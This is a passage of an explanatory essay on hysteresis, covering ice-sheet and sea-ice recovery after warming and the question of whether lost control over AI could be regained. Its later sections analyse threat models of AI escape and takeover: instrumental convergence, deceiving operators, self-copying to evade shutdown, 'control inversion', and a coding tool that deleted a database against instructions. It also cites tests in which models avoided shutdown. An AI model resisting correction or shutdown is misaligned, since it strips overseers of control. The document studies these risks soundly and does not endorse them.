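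The two studies disagree more about how much cooling the ice needs to regrow. In the preprint, the temperatures at which Antarctica loses and regains the same volume of ice differ by up to 4.5 °C, compared with 2.5 °C in the earlier study. The largest difference in volume at a given temperature is 35 metres of sea-level equivalent instead of 20. Swierczek-Jereczek and colleagues attribute these larger differences to two modelling choices that make the ice more sensitive to the ocean, which also delays regrowth as the climate cools. They let tides carry seawater a short way under the grounded ice and melt it there, as recent observations suggest, and they assume that friction at the base stops increasing once the ice slides fast.

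Cooling can even increase ice loss at first. In one model run, the planet warmed to 2.3 °C above its pre-industrial temperature, just past the threshold for West Antarctica, and then cooled back to the pre-industrial level. During the cooling, the ice sheet lost enough ice to raise sea level by roughly another metre, because cooler air brought less snow while the ocean was still too warm for the lost ice to regrow. The study estimates that a West Antarctic collapse would commit the world to a total of 3.5 to 4.5 metres of sea-level rise. It calls the loss irreversible in practical terms because people are unlikely to cool the planet below its pre-industrial temperature. A new ice age would reverse the loss, so it is not strictly an absorbing state.

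The ice in East Antarctica's Wilkes basin collapses at 5.9 °C of warming and does not recover until warming falls below 1 °C, which is less than today's level.

### What rests on models alone

Nobody has observed an ice sheet complete such a loop. The glaciers that flow into the Amundsen Sea in West Antarctica have sped up over recent decades, and some researchers think that a collapse has already begun there. Geological evidence from the past five million years agrees with Garbe and colleagues' warming curve up to 4 °C. Older evidence suggests that Antarctica was last ice-free about 34 million years ago, when the world was some 6 to 8 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. All this supports the claim that Antarctica loses a great deal of ice in a warm climate. Reversibility depends on how cold the world must get before the ice returns, and this evidence does much less to establish that.

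The exact thresholds are also uncertain. Both models divide Antarctica into squares 16 kilometres wide, which Swierczek-Jereczek and colleagues consider too coarse to give reliable thresholds for collapses that begin at the grounding line. Garbe and colleagues found that the threshold for West Antarctica depended heavily on the model's resolution and settings. Neither study includes the climate's response to the loss of ice, which would add to the warming by exposing dark rock and open water that absorb more sunlight. There are strong physical reasons to expect hysteresis in Antarctica, and two teams using different models both found it. But the models share many assumptions, and their estimates of its size differ by almost a factor of two.

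### Why sea ice comes back

Sea ice is frozen seawater, usually a few metres thick at most, and its loss feeds itself too. Ice reflects most sunlight, whereas open water absorbs most of it, warms up and melts more ice. This ice–albedo feedback led to speculation that Arctic summer ice might disappear abruptly and not return even if the climate cooled. Two teams tested this in climate models, one by pushing the ice away from its equilibrium state and the other by raising and lowering the driver.

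Tietsche, Notz and colleagues (2011), in *Recovery mechanisms of Arctic summer sea ice*, turned all the sea ice in a simulated Arctic into water on 1 July and then let the model run freely. They chose the date to maximise the feedback, because the water would have refrozen at once with an earlier start and missed the strongest sunshine with a later one. They did this in 15 years between about 1980 and 2060. The summer ice returned to the extent normal for the climate of the time, typically within two years. Recovery took longest in the runs from around 1980, when there was more ice to replace.

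In the first summer, the open water absorbed about 25 watts per square metre more sunlight than usual. But by November it was losing almost 40 watts per square metre more heat than usual, because there was no thick ice to insulate it from the cold air. Some of that heat escaped to space, and because the Arctic air was warmer, less heat flowed in from further south. When ice formed, it thickened quickly, because thin ice lets heat out of the water much faster than thick ice does. The more ice is missing in autumn, the more heat the ocean loses in winter, and this stabilising feedback outweighs the ice–albedo feedback in summer. According to RealClimate (2011), a blog by climate scientists, the ice–albedo feedback is too weak on its own to hold the ice at a very low level.

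A quick recovery from one ice-free summer does not rule out hysteresis under long-lasting warming, when the deep ocean also heats up. Armour and colleagues (2011), in *The reversibility of sea ice loss in a state-of-the-art climate model*, therefore raised simulated carbon dioxide until the Arctic was ice-free all year, then lowered it until the ice came back. Cecilia Bitz, one of the team, said in Worldwide Universities Network's *Model shows polar ice caps can recover from warmer climate-induced melting* that they had expected the winter ice to vanish at four times the current level of carbon dioxide, but had to go past eight times. By then the planet was about 6 °C warmer. As it cooled, summer ice returned along the same path by which it had disappeared. Winter ice returned more slowly, but Armour and colleagues found no sign of a second stable state and attribute the delay to the ocean's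 slow cooling.

These results also come from models, and each comes from only one. Simpler models of polar ice do sometimes have more than one stable state, but according to Tietsche and colleagues, these models' results depend strongly on how they represent large-scale processes such as the movement of heat.

Sea ice can regrow in a winter, but an ice sheet grows from snow, and at 10 centimetres of ice a year it would take 30,000 years to build up three kilometres, even if none flowed away. Slow growth delays recovery, but hysteresis arises because ice loss also changes the conditions for regrowth, leaving a lower surface or a flooded basin that a cold winter does not undo. The bedrock provides a stabilising feedback by rising when the weight of the ice comes off it, which makes the water at the grounding line shallower and lifts the remaining ice into colder air. When Swierczek-Jereczek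 and colleagues held the bedrock still in their simulations, Antarctica lost the same amount of ice at warming levels up to 2.5 °C lower. Rising bedrock offers considerable protection, but it acts slowly and does not remove the hysteresis.

### How long a threshold can be exceeded

So far the temperature has changed slowly enough for the ice to nearly keep up. If it rises past a threshold and comes back quickly, the ice may not have time to collapse. In Garbe and colleagues' simulation, much of West Antarctica still looked intact at 1 to 2 °C while the temperature was rising, but the runs at a fixed temperature showed that large parts of it would eventually be lost. The ice had passed its threshold but had barely begun to respond.

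The mathematics of folds shows how much time there is. Close to a fold, and in suitably scaled units, the state x changes at the rate

dx/dt = m + x²,

where m is the distance of the driver beyond its threshold. While m is negative, there is a stable resting level at x = −√(−m) and an unstable one at x = +√(−m). They meet and vanish when m reaches zero. Once m is positive, x can only rise, most slowly near zero, where x² adds almost nothing to m. The time x takes to get from far below zero to far above it is

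∫ dx/(m + x²) = π/√m.

The passage takes about 31 units of time at m = 0.01 and about 16 at m = 0.04, so exceeding the threshold by four times as much halves the time available.

In a real overshoot the driver rises, peaks and falls, rather than jumping to a fixed value and staying there. *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds* (Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber, 2017) gives the rule for this case. In the units above, the system escapes collapse if it spends less than 2/√m beyond the threshold, where m is now the peak value. A peak of 0.04 allows 10 units of time, and one of 0.01 allows 20.

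They checked the rule against a simple model of the Indian monsoon, which shuts down if haze, for instance, reflects too much sunlight over the subcontinent. The threshold is about 53% of sunlight reflected. The monsoon survived about 30 years above the threshold when the peak was 0.5 percentage points over it, but only about 15 years when the peak was 2 points over.

A system can be saved even after its state, x, has moved a long way. As the driver falls back below the threshold, the stable and unstable resting levels reappear together at x = 0, and x may already be above both. In that case, if the driver keeps falling quickly, the unstable level rises past x, which is then back in its old basin of attraction and returns to the stable level. If the driver stops just below the threshold, the unstable level stays below x, and x runs away. The driver therefore has to fall quickly to some way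 below the threshold.

How long an overshoot can safely last depends on how quickly the system recovers. *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues, 2021) restates the rule in a form that applies to warming. Let τ be the time the system takes to recover from a small disturbance at the final temperature. Let χ be the peak's height above the threshold, divided by the distance from the threshold down to the final temperature. The overshoot is safe if it lasts less than about 4τ/√χ. Suppose the threshold is 2 °C, the peak is 3 °C and the final temperature is 1.5 °C. Then χ is 2, and the limit is about 2.8τ. A system that recovers in 100 years can spend about 280 years beyond the threshold, but one that recovers in two years can spend less than six. If human skills fade slowly under heavy use of AI and also have a fold, a similar limit would apply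 to how long heavy use could safely last.

Ritchie and colleagues applied the idea to simple models of four parts of the climate. One model represents the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, with a threshold of 4 °C of warming. The modelled circulation collapsed after an overshoot of 1 °C in which the temperature took about 3,500 years to settle at 1.5 °C, but it survived an overshoot twice as large that took 1,150 years. A modelled ice cap with a threshold of 2 °C survived a peak of 3 °C if the temperature was back at 1.5 °C within 400 years.

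The size of an overshoot can matter more for some systems, and its length more for others. When warming peaked at 3.5 °C and took 350 years to settle, the ice cap disappeared but the Amazon forest was unharmed, because the forest has a higher threshold. When warming peaked at 5 °C and took only 120 years to settle, the ice cap survived but the forest died. Fast systems like the forest therefore limit how high warming can peak, while slow systems with low thresholds, like the ice cap, limit where it can settle.

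These examples show that the timing works as the theory predicts, but they are poor guides to actual ice sheets. The ice-cap model is a single equation for the latitude of the ice edge, based on the ice–albedo feedback. It contains no flowing ice, sinking surface or grounding line. The models also leave out random variation. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber had shown that, with enough of it, a system may tip before the driver reaches the threshold. Each model also covers one system in isolation, whereas in reality the collapse of one could bring another closer to its threshold.

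Scientists also disagreed about how the public would take the result. Peter Cox, a co-author, said in Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) that the result means "there is always value in trying to slow and reverse climate change". Another researcher, Steven Lade, worried that people would misread it as permission to wait a century or more.

### Greenland after an overshoot

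*Overshooting the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet* (Bochow, Poltronieri and colleagues, 2023) tests the idea more realistically, using two detailed ice-sheet models. In the simulations, temperature rises until 2100, falls to a chosen level over 100 to 10,000 years, and then stays there until about 100,000 years have passed. If the temperature never falls, the ice sheet abruptly collapses above 2.3 °C of global warming in one model, PISM-dEBM, and above 1.7 °C in the other, Yelmo-REMBO.

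When cooling took only a century, the height of the peak did not affect the final outcome. If warming fell to 1.5 °C or less by 2200, Greenland kept most of its ice and sea level rose by less than a metre in the long term, even after a peak of more than 6 °C. The ice sheet could survive such a peak because it responds slowly. Under the most extreme sustained warming in the study, it took up to 5,000 years to disappear.

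Slower cooling leads to more ice loss. With a final temperature of 0.5 °C above pre-industrial, sea level rose by around half a metre before the ice began to regrow if the cooling took less than 500 years, and by less than 1.25 metres if it took 1,000. If the cooling took 10,000 years after one of the highest peaks, the rise was at least 5 metres in PISM-dEBM and 7 metres, equivalent to the whole ice sheet, in Yelmo-REMBO. In every one of these runs, the ice eventually grew back to about its present volume. At 0.5 °C, even the complete loss of Greenland's ice is therefore a case of lag in these models, but people living on the coast would face higher seas for thousands of years before the ice regrew.

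Closer to the threshold, only one of the two models shows hysteresis. In Yelmo-REMBO, the ice does not fully regrow after a long overshoot if the temperature settles within about half a degree below the threshold. In PISM-dEBM, the collapse is abrupt but reversible, and the ice always returned to the volume it would have had at the same temperature without an overshoot. Bochow and colleagues think one reason is that PISM-dEBM has intermediate stable states, with about 50 to 90 per cent of today's ice, which the rising bedrock helps to maintain. In one run, the ice sheet lost 40 per cent of its volume and then recovered to about 75 per cent while the temperature stayed the same.

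Greenland may have less room for error than these figures suggest. Bochow and colleagues note that the Arctic has recently warmed faster than they assumed, and if that continued, Greenland would reach its threshold at a lower level of global warming. The fastest recoveries would also be hard to achieve. To cut warming from 6 °C to 1.5 °C in a century, people would have to remove enormous amounts of carbon dioxide from the air, and Ritchie and colleagues caution that such a rapid fall may be beyond available technology. The ice sheet's slow response gives people time to reverse the warming, but this helps only if they are able to lower the temperature.

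According to Swierczek-Jereczek and colleagues, every realistic projection takes the world past their threshold for West Antarctica's collapse, roughly 2 °C of warming, by 2100. They accept that passing the threshold does not by itself trigger the collapse, but note that a collapse is likely over the coming millennium in other projections. Their own simulations cannot show how quickly the temperature would have to fall to prevent it, because they changed the temperature over many thousands of years. Bringing warming somewhat below the threshold might be enough if it happened in time, but otherwise the world would have to become colder than it was before industrialisation.

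## The view that lost control over AI could not be regained

Some researchers think that a loss of control over an advanced AI system would be permanent because the system could stop people from withdrawing it, whereas ice cannot stop people from cooling the climate.

Comparing AI with a lake or an ice sheet requires identifying a driver and a state. The driver could be the capability of AI systems, meaning the difficulty of the tasks they can do, or the extent of their use, meaning how many are running and how much they have access to. A system that had escaped from its operators would still count as in use, even though nobody had chosen to run it. The state is people's ability to correct, replace or stop these systems.

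The two drivers, capability and use, can fall separately. If a bank stops using an AI system but the developer keeps a copy, use falls but the capability still exists. If the bank gives the same job to a weaker model, capability falls but the bank relies on AI as much as before. The argument that control could not be regained is mostly about capability. People's dependence on AI, which comes from use, is a separate reason to expect a lasting loss.

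*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which fails if any of the three fails. People cannot correct an AI system if they do not notice what it is doing, cannot agree on a response, or cannot act in time. One party can also lose control while another keeps it. A hospital might be unable to stop its scheduling software while the supplier could still do so within minutes. A loss of control is permanent, in the sense that matters here, only if nobody can reverse it.

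### What counts as losing control

According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), early work on AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a single threshold, with a sufficiently capable system either remaining under human control or not. Later definitions allow for degrees of loss, but they differ on whether the loss has to last.

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), counts a scenario as loss of control only if AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or ...". The first edition instead required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) keep that older wording in the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities.

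The European Union's definition is broader. It appears in a code of practice that independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the code as voluntary. The code covers people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", without specifying for how long. It mentions difficulty of reversal only as something that can contribute to a risk, not as an essential feature.

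Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use one incident to show how much these definitions differ. An AI coding tool deleted a company's live database after people had told it not to change anything. The EU's wording, read literally, covers this case, although Stix and colleagues doubt that its drafters meant it to. The definition in the *International AI Safety Report* excludes it because people easily regained control.

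They propose grading cases by severity and persistence instead. A "deviation" does limited harm and is easy to contain. "Bounded loss of control" does great harm and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict loss of control" is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. A cost of about $1.4 billion separates the first two grades, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for national emergencies.

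Stix and colleagues searched 130 publications to see what researchers mean by loss of control. They found 40 scenarios, of which 12 were specific enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight of those were bounded, and the other four ended in human extinction. In one of the bounded scenarios, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, but people eventually take the affected machines offline and slowly recover.

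These numbers describe what authors have imagined, so they are no guide to how likely a permanent loss is. They are also little evidence of whether severe losses would be hard to reverse. Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence, so they used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence. The worst scenarios in their graph are therefore also the most persistent by construction. They also use "persistence" to mean the difficulty of stopping further harm. They compare this to halting a row of falling dominoes, which does not require standing the fallen ones up again.

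The *International AI Safety Report* counts an event as a loss of control only if it could not be easily reversed. This makes sense for a report about severe risks, but it is not evidence that an actual failure of control would last. The definition also leaves open whether regaining control would be impossible, as with an absorbing state, or only very difficult, as it might be with hysteresis. The substantive question is whether an initial failure, in which people discover that they cannot correct or stop an AI system, would develop into a state they could not get out of.

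### A state that defends itself

Those who expect a permanent loss of control usually have in mind an AI system that actively resists correction. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, distinguish this kind of system from one that is merely unpredictable, and consider the resistant kind much harder to recover from.

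The argument begins with a system that pursues some goal its developers did not intend. Even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, it would have a reason to avoid being switched off or retrained. If its goal is to win as many contracts as possible, for example, it will win none after people switch it off, and fewer if they retrain it to do something else. Almost any other goal would give it the same reason. Money, computers and influence help with most goals, so it would also have reasons to acquire them. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. It implies that a sufficiently capable system might deceive its operators, hide what it had done or resist shutdown.

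Each success in evading control would make the next one easier. If an AI system could mislead the people monitoring it, they would have no reason to restrict its access to other computers. With that access it could copy itself, and switching off the original would then achieve little. Hysteresis requires this kind of self-reinforcing feedback.

This resembles a lake where murky water kills the plants that would have cleared it. But unlike the fish that remained in Lake Veluwe after managers removed bream, an AI system could adapt to each measure people took, and perhaps prepare for it in advance. A cut in its capability that would have been enough to regain control one month might be too small the next.

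AI also differs from lakes and ice sheets in how people lower the driver. Managers can cut the phosphorus flowing into a lake however murky the water is. But to lower the capability or use of AI, people have to replace or stop systems, which they can no longer do once they have lost control. In an extreme case, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) calls "control inversion", the AI system comes to control the people who were supposed to control it, and they might then work to keep it running.

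The argument is strong for a system that has such goals and is good enough at pursuing them, but it does not show that an initial failure would usually involve such a system. The tool that deleted the database did serious damage, yet no one has reported that it tried to keep its operators from stopping it.

### Six obstacles to switching off

British officials asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. Sourbut's reply became an essay, *Can't we just unplug it?*, which lists six properties that would make shutdown difficult and discusses who would have an incentive to bring them about. It leaves aside whether a system would want to avoid shutdown.

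| Property | Why it makes switching off harder | Who has the clearest incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system becomes powerful before people can react | Developers competing for customers |
| Imperceptibility | People do not notice its growing power or harmful aims in time | The system itself |
| Robustness | No single machine or part is essential | Developers, who want a reliable service |
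| Dependence | Switching it off would harm people who rely on it | Developers competing for customers |
| Defence | It can fight back, or threaten to | The system itself |
| Expansionism | It copies itself, spreads or grows | The system itself |

Enough of any one of the six could make a system very hard to switch off. Some would arise from ordinary business decisions. Engineers already spread important services over many machines so that they keep running if a few lose power. Sourbut sees no clear remedy for this kind of robustness. According to the essay, the first serious obstacles are likely to come from dependence, including emotional attachment to AI systems, because people who would lose something in a shutdown would oppose it.

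Some of the six properties support permanence more than others. Rapidity and imperceptibility could make people act late, but late action might still work. Dependence could make people reluctant to act at all, although they might act anyway if the danger became bad enough. Defence and expansionism are the most worrying, because they would still obstruct people who had noticed the problem and agreed to shut the system down. A system might defend itself with weapons, cyberattacks, propaganda or legal protection. It could also hold these in reserve as a deterrent, and people might then never try to shut it down.

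### Too late before anything has happened

Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that people could lose their last chance to prevent a takeover years before any AI system visibly held power. He considers the date that matters for planning to be the "point of no return", when those trying to reduce the risk from AI can no longer reduce it much.

Kokotajlo gives three examples, and in all of them humans would still be running companies and governments. In the first, a developer keeps a superhuman system isolated but does not know how to make its goals safe, and rivals are about to build and release their own. In the second, weaker AI systems are spread throughout the economy and earn so much money that political opposition prevents any slowdown. In the third, AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that governments cannot be persuaded to take the risk seriously.

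An ice sheet can also look largely intact after passing its threshold, but fast enough cooling could still save it. The point of no return comes later than the threshold, and how much later depends on how quickly people can lower the temperature. If they could do it within a century, they could start later than if they needed a thousand years.

The date also depends on who is acting. Researchers who warn about AI might lose their influence while a government could still order companies to shut systems down. In the second and third examples, people may well be technically able to stop AI systems but lack the will or agreement to do so. That could be just as disastrous if it lasted long enough for more dangerous systems to appear. But political opposition can weaken, for instance after a serious accident, so these examples do not show that the ability to stop AI would be gone for good. In the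 first example, however, the developer cannot stop its rivals and has no safe system to use against theirs.

Control may not be lost on a single date. Kokotajlo accepts that people could lose influence over the future gradually, over several years, and that this may already have begun. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* contrasts a quick takeover with a slow build-up of vulnerabilities that ends in a sudden loss once a trigger point is reached. Caribbean reefs followed the second pattern, when years of fishing left the coral vulnerable to a disease of sea urchins. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", because people may be unable to tell when it happened. That makes them more likely to miss a threshold, but it doesn't determine whether they could return after crossing it.

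### A trapped state or a stuck driver

If people somehow managed to shut down every copy of an AI system that resists shutdown, its resistance would end. Anything that still kept them from regaining control would have to have another cause, such as skills people had lost or damage the system had already done.

When a lake shows hysteresis, managers can cut the inflow to its old level and the water stays green, so they need a deeper cut than they had planned. If the argument from self-preservation is right, people who lost control of an AI system would be unable to intervene at all. The loss of control could last just as long as the lake's trapped state, but reversing it would require finding a way to intervene.

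Hysteresis proper could still occur if people were able to weaken the system without removing it. A system might need great capability to escape but much less to stay free, once it had copies in many places. Suppose the number of copies, N, changes at the rate

dN/dt = gN(1 − N/M) − K,

where g is the weekly growth rate while computers are plentiful, M is the largest number of copies that the available computers can run, and K is the number that people remove each week. As an invented example, let g be 10 per cent, M be 50,000 and K be 500. An outbreak of 5,000 copies then dies out, because it produces only 450 new ones a week. An outbreak of 6,000 produces 528, so it keeps growing and settles at about 44,000.

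People might then cut the growth rate to 7 per cent, say by fixing the security flaws through which the system spreads. That would have kept the outbreak of 6,000 from taking hold, but it would only shrink the established population to about 41,000. To eliminate that population, they would have to cut the growth rate below 4 per cent or, at 7 per cent, either remove more than 875 copies a week or limit the available computers so that they could run fewer than about 28,500 copies. Once the population was gone, the original effort of 500 a week would be enough to eliminate a small new outbreak.

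The loop in the example depends on people being able to remove only a fixed number of copies each week, perhaps because investigators have to track down each one. If a method that finds one copy finds the others just as easily, people can remove a fixed share of them. With a growth rate of 10 per cent, removing slightly more than 10 per cent a week would eventually clear an outbreak of any size, so there would be no second threshold and no hysteresis. The example also assumes that the copies do not change in response to attempts to remove them. People who make the argument from self-preservation dispute this assumption.

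An absorbing state requires more than either kind of loop. Extinction would qualify, since nobody would be left to regain control. If people survived, the AI would have to defeat every later attempt to remove it, including attempts with methods not yet invented. A loss of control could therefore last decades and cause immense harm without being permanent.

Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. If faulty AI systems brought down a country's payment network, its people would have lost control over something important, but nothing would be working to stop them from restoring it. Recovery might be slow, but the self-preservation argument would not apply.

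### What a permanent loss would require

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a severe loss of control: AI systems must be able to undermine human control, tend to do so, and be deployed where they have the opportunity. The relevant capabilities include making and carrying out long plans, deceiving and persuading people, recognising tests, evading monitoring, and copying themselves to other computers. A system would have to combine several of these over a long period in the real world. Its opportunity to do so depends on how it is used as well as what it is capable of, since a system that can make payments and run code on outside computers has many more ways to spread than one that can only answer questions.

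An AI system may need to get past its operators only once to escape their control. To make the loss of control last, it must also keep running despite attempts to shut it down, for example by moving to new computers or deterring the people trying to regain control. Evidence that AI systems can deceive their developers is relevant to whether they could escape control, but it does not show that they could prevent people from regaining it.

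In tests, some AI models have acted to avoid being shut down or replaced, but they lacked the ability to escape human control permanently. The Singapore Consensus, published in July 2026, judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough for a loss of control, but that evidence of the relevant capabilities was growing. It noted that some AI agents already earned money to keep themselves running, and reported concern among scientists that such systems could become an "invasive species in cyberspace".

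Uuk and colleagues assessed the quality of the evidence in 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. They rated the overall case "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Self-preservation and autonomous replication bear most directly on whether a loss of control would last. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible" but autonomous replication only "speculative", because the two studies of replication pointed in opposite directions.

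Those ratings cover systems available up to mid-2025, and AI has advanced a good deal since. Low ratings mostly reflect artificial tests that may not carry over to real use, so they don't prove that the abilities are absent. Some ratings may also be too high, because Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and striking positive results tend to attract more attention than negative ones.

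According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Better experiments could narrow the disagreement about individual capabilities, but they are less likely to settle whether people could recover from a full loss of control, because no responsible researcher would release a system that might escape permanently to test this.

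## The view that human dependence would outlast a cutback in AI

People might also fail to regain control even if no AI system resisted them. Suppose a hospital has used AI to read its scans for fifteen years. The older radiologists have retired, the younger ones have rarely read a scan alone, and the hospital no longer trains anyone to do so. The managers can switch the system off, but patients would then go undiagnosed, so the managers might keep it running even after they came to distrust it.

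People who leave a task to AI practise it less, so their unaided work gets worse and AI looks better by comparison. They then leave more of the task to AI. Organisations strengthen this feedback loop when they close training schemes and let go of the staff who could teach.

If this feedback is strong enough, a cutback in AI could fail in two ways. People might keep using AI even after it became less capable, because their own skills had declined even further. Or they might stop using it but not regain their old abilities.

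### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests as well as they do partly because people can vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because none of these systems has ever been able to run without people. Employers need workers, so they pay wages, and the wages give people influence over what the economy produces. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideologies have needed living followers, which limited the damage they could do.

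If AI took over most of this work, those pressures would weaken without anyone intending it. Governments that live off oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar of a government that lived off taxes on AI profits. Autonomous weapons might fire on a crowd when soldiers would refuse. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of human influence gradual disempowerment, and it could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its owner wanted.

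Human ability could start to fall before AI is good enough to replace it, just because people expect that AI soon will be. If students and employers think that AI will soon do a certain kind of work, they have less reason to invest in the skills for it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more likely.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed the problem, they might not be able to use one institution to rein in another, because influence flows in both directions. A government can regulate companies, but companies that profit from automation can also lobby the government and shape public opinion. Remedies may also backfire. If a government taxed AI profits and distributed the money to people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on the government for income, but the government would no longer depend on them for taxes.

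Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could be "effectively irreversible". They mostly explain why nobody would cut AI back, and say much less about what would happen if somebody did. By their own reasoning, people have influence because others need them. If AI became much less capable, employers would need workers again and governments would need taxpayers, so much of that influence ought to return. It would fail to return only if something else had changed in the meantime, such as the law, the ownership of land and companies, or people's ability to do the work. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, speculates that public institutions could lose their expertise for good, because rebuilding it would compete for funding with AI systems that already did the job.

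### Resistance as a brake

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues include many processes that reinforce the loss of human influence and hardly any that oppose it. People in their account mostly look on, whereas disruptive technologies have often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win protection against AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

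Resistance could also begin before very powerful AI arrives, because people who expect it may act on that expectation and change the course of its development. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". The outcome may also differ between countries. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, China's government controls its companies tightly, and the United States has mostly left AI developers alone. Jedlička therefore expects paths that diverge and sometimes reverse, rather than a steady movement towards the same outcome everywhere.

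An argument for permanence is seriously flawed if it leaves out stabilising feedbacks, as speculation about Arctic sea ice did. But a stabilising feedback has to be strong enough to matter, and Jedlička does not estimate how strong resistance would be. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, so the historical cases are not encouraging. Jedlička also allows that disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest broke out, that a failed revolt could entrench the existing order, and that people could lose control permanently.

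Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that competition would eliminate companies and states that held back from using AI, and that AI surveillance could let governments stop protests before they grew. Their argument is a better answer to the claim that a revolt would succeed than to the claim that one would happen. It also leaves room for differences between countries, which matter a great deal for recovery because a country that had kept its skilled workers could train people from one that had not.

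Four mathematical models published in 2026 show that the reinforcing feedback can produce hysteresis if people learn, forget and make choices as the equations assume. The models do not show that hysteresis actually occurs, and verbal arguments cannot settle whether the feedback is strong enough to cause it.

### When practice no longer rebuilds a skill

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models people's ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This capacity, z, runs from 0 to 1 and changes at the rate

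dz/dt = ηs·z²(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z.

Here s measures how much people diagnose problems, test ideas and correct mistakes for themselves. The first term is the capacity they build by doing so, at a speed set by η, and the second is the capacity they lose when they don't, at a speed set by ρ. Without AI, s is 0.85. AI that simply supplies answers lowers s, to 0.25 at full use.

Capacity can rest at zero, or wherever building and fading balance, which means where

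z(1 − z) = ρ(1 − s)/(ηs).

The left-hand side cannot exceed 0.25. With Battu's illustrative values, η = 4 and ρ = 1, the right-hand side passes 0.25 when s drops below 0.5. This point is a fold, and AI use reaches it at 58 per cent of its maximum. Beyond the fold, capacity declines towards zero from any starting point.

Now suppose people give up AI completely, so that s returns to 0.85. The right-hand side is then 0.044, and the equation has two solutions: z = 0.954, which is stable, and z = 0.046, which is the border between the two basins of attraction. Capacity returns to 0.954 if it is above 0.046 when AI use ends, but if people have lost more than about 95 per cent of the capacity they started with, and so are below 0.046, it keeps fading even though nobody uses AI.

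Solving the equation for full AI use shows capacity falling from 0.95 to 0.5 in 1.2 units of time, to 0.1 in 4.0 and to 0.046 in 5.1. If people stop using AI after 4 units, capacity returns to 0.9 within another 6. If they stop after 5.2, it never recovers by itself. The length of a unit depends on the skill. If people who did no problem-solving of their own would lose half their capacity in a year, capacity would no longer recover by itself after a little over seven years of full AI use.

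People would have less time to act if they cut AI use only partially than if they stopped using it. If they cut it to 30 per cent of its maximum, the border would lie at 0.14, and they would have to act within 3.4 units of time.

Cutting AI use alone could not free people from the trap, even if they stopped using it entirely. In that sense the low state is absorbing, like a lake that stays green with no phosphorus flowing in. But retraining could still free them by lifting capacity back above 0.046. They could also practise more than they did before AI existed, and if that raised s to 0.95, the border would fall to 0.013. Some AI systems might help, for example by asking users for their own diagnosis before showing an answer.

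The trap depends on the square in z². When capacity halves, the rate of fading also halves, but a given amount of practice becomes only about a quarter as effective at rebuilding capacity, so weak skills are disproportionately hard to rebuild. If the equation used z instead, building and fading would shrink together, and capacity would recover from any level above zero once AI was gone. Full AI use would then reduce capacity to 0.25, and removing AI would reverse the loss.

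Values between and beyond these two cases give very different borders.

| Power of z in the building term | Capacity below which recovery fails without AI |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 1.5 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.24 |

With a power of 1.5, people would have to lose nearly all their skill before they were trapped, but with a power of 3, only about three-quarters of it. Battu does not estimate the power from data. The argument for a value above 1 is that rebuilding a weak skill takes mentors, working routines and some existing knowledge, which tend to disappear along with the skill. This is more convincing for a profession than for one person, because a doctor who is out of practice can learn from colleagues unless they are all out of practice too.

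Battu proposes an experiment that could detect the trap. Researchers would bring randomly chosen groups to the same level of AI use, some of them after a period of much heavier use, and then test everyone on unfamiliar problems without AI. If the groups performed equally well, their past AI use would not matter. If a difference lasted until retraining removed it, that would be evidence of hysteresis, provided the researchers had waited long enough to rule out slow recovery.

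### Why a less useful AI might keep its users

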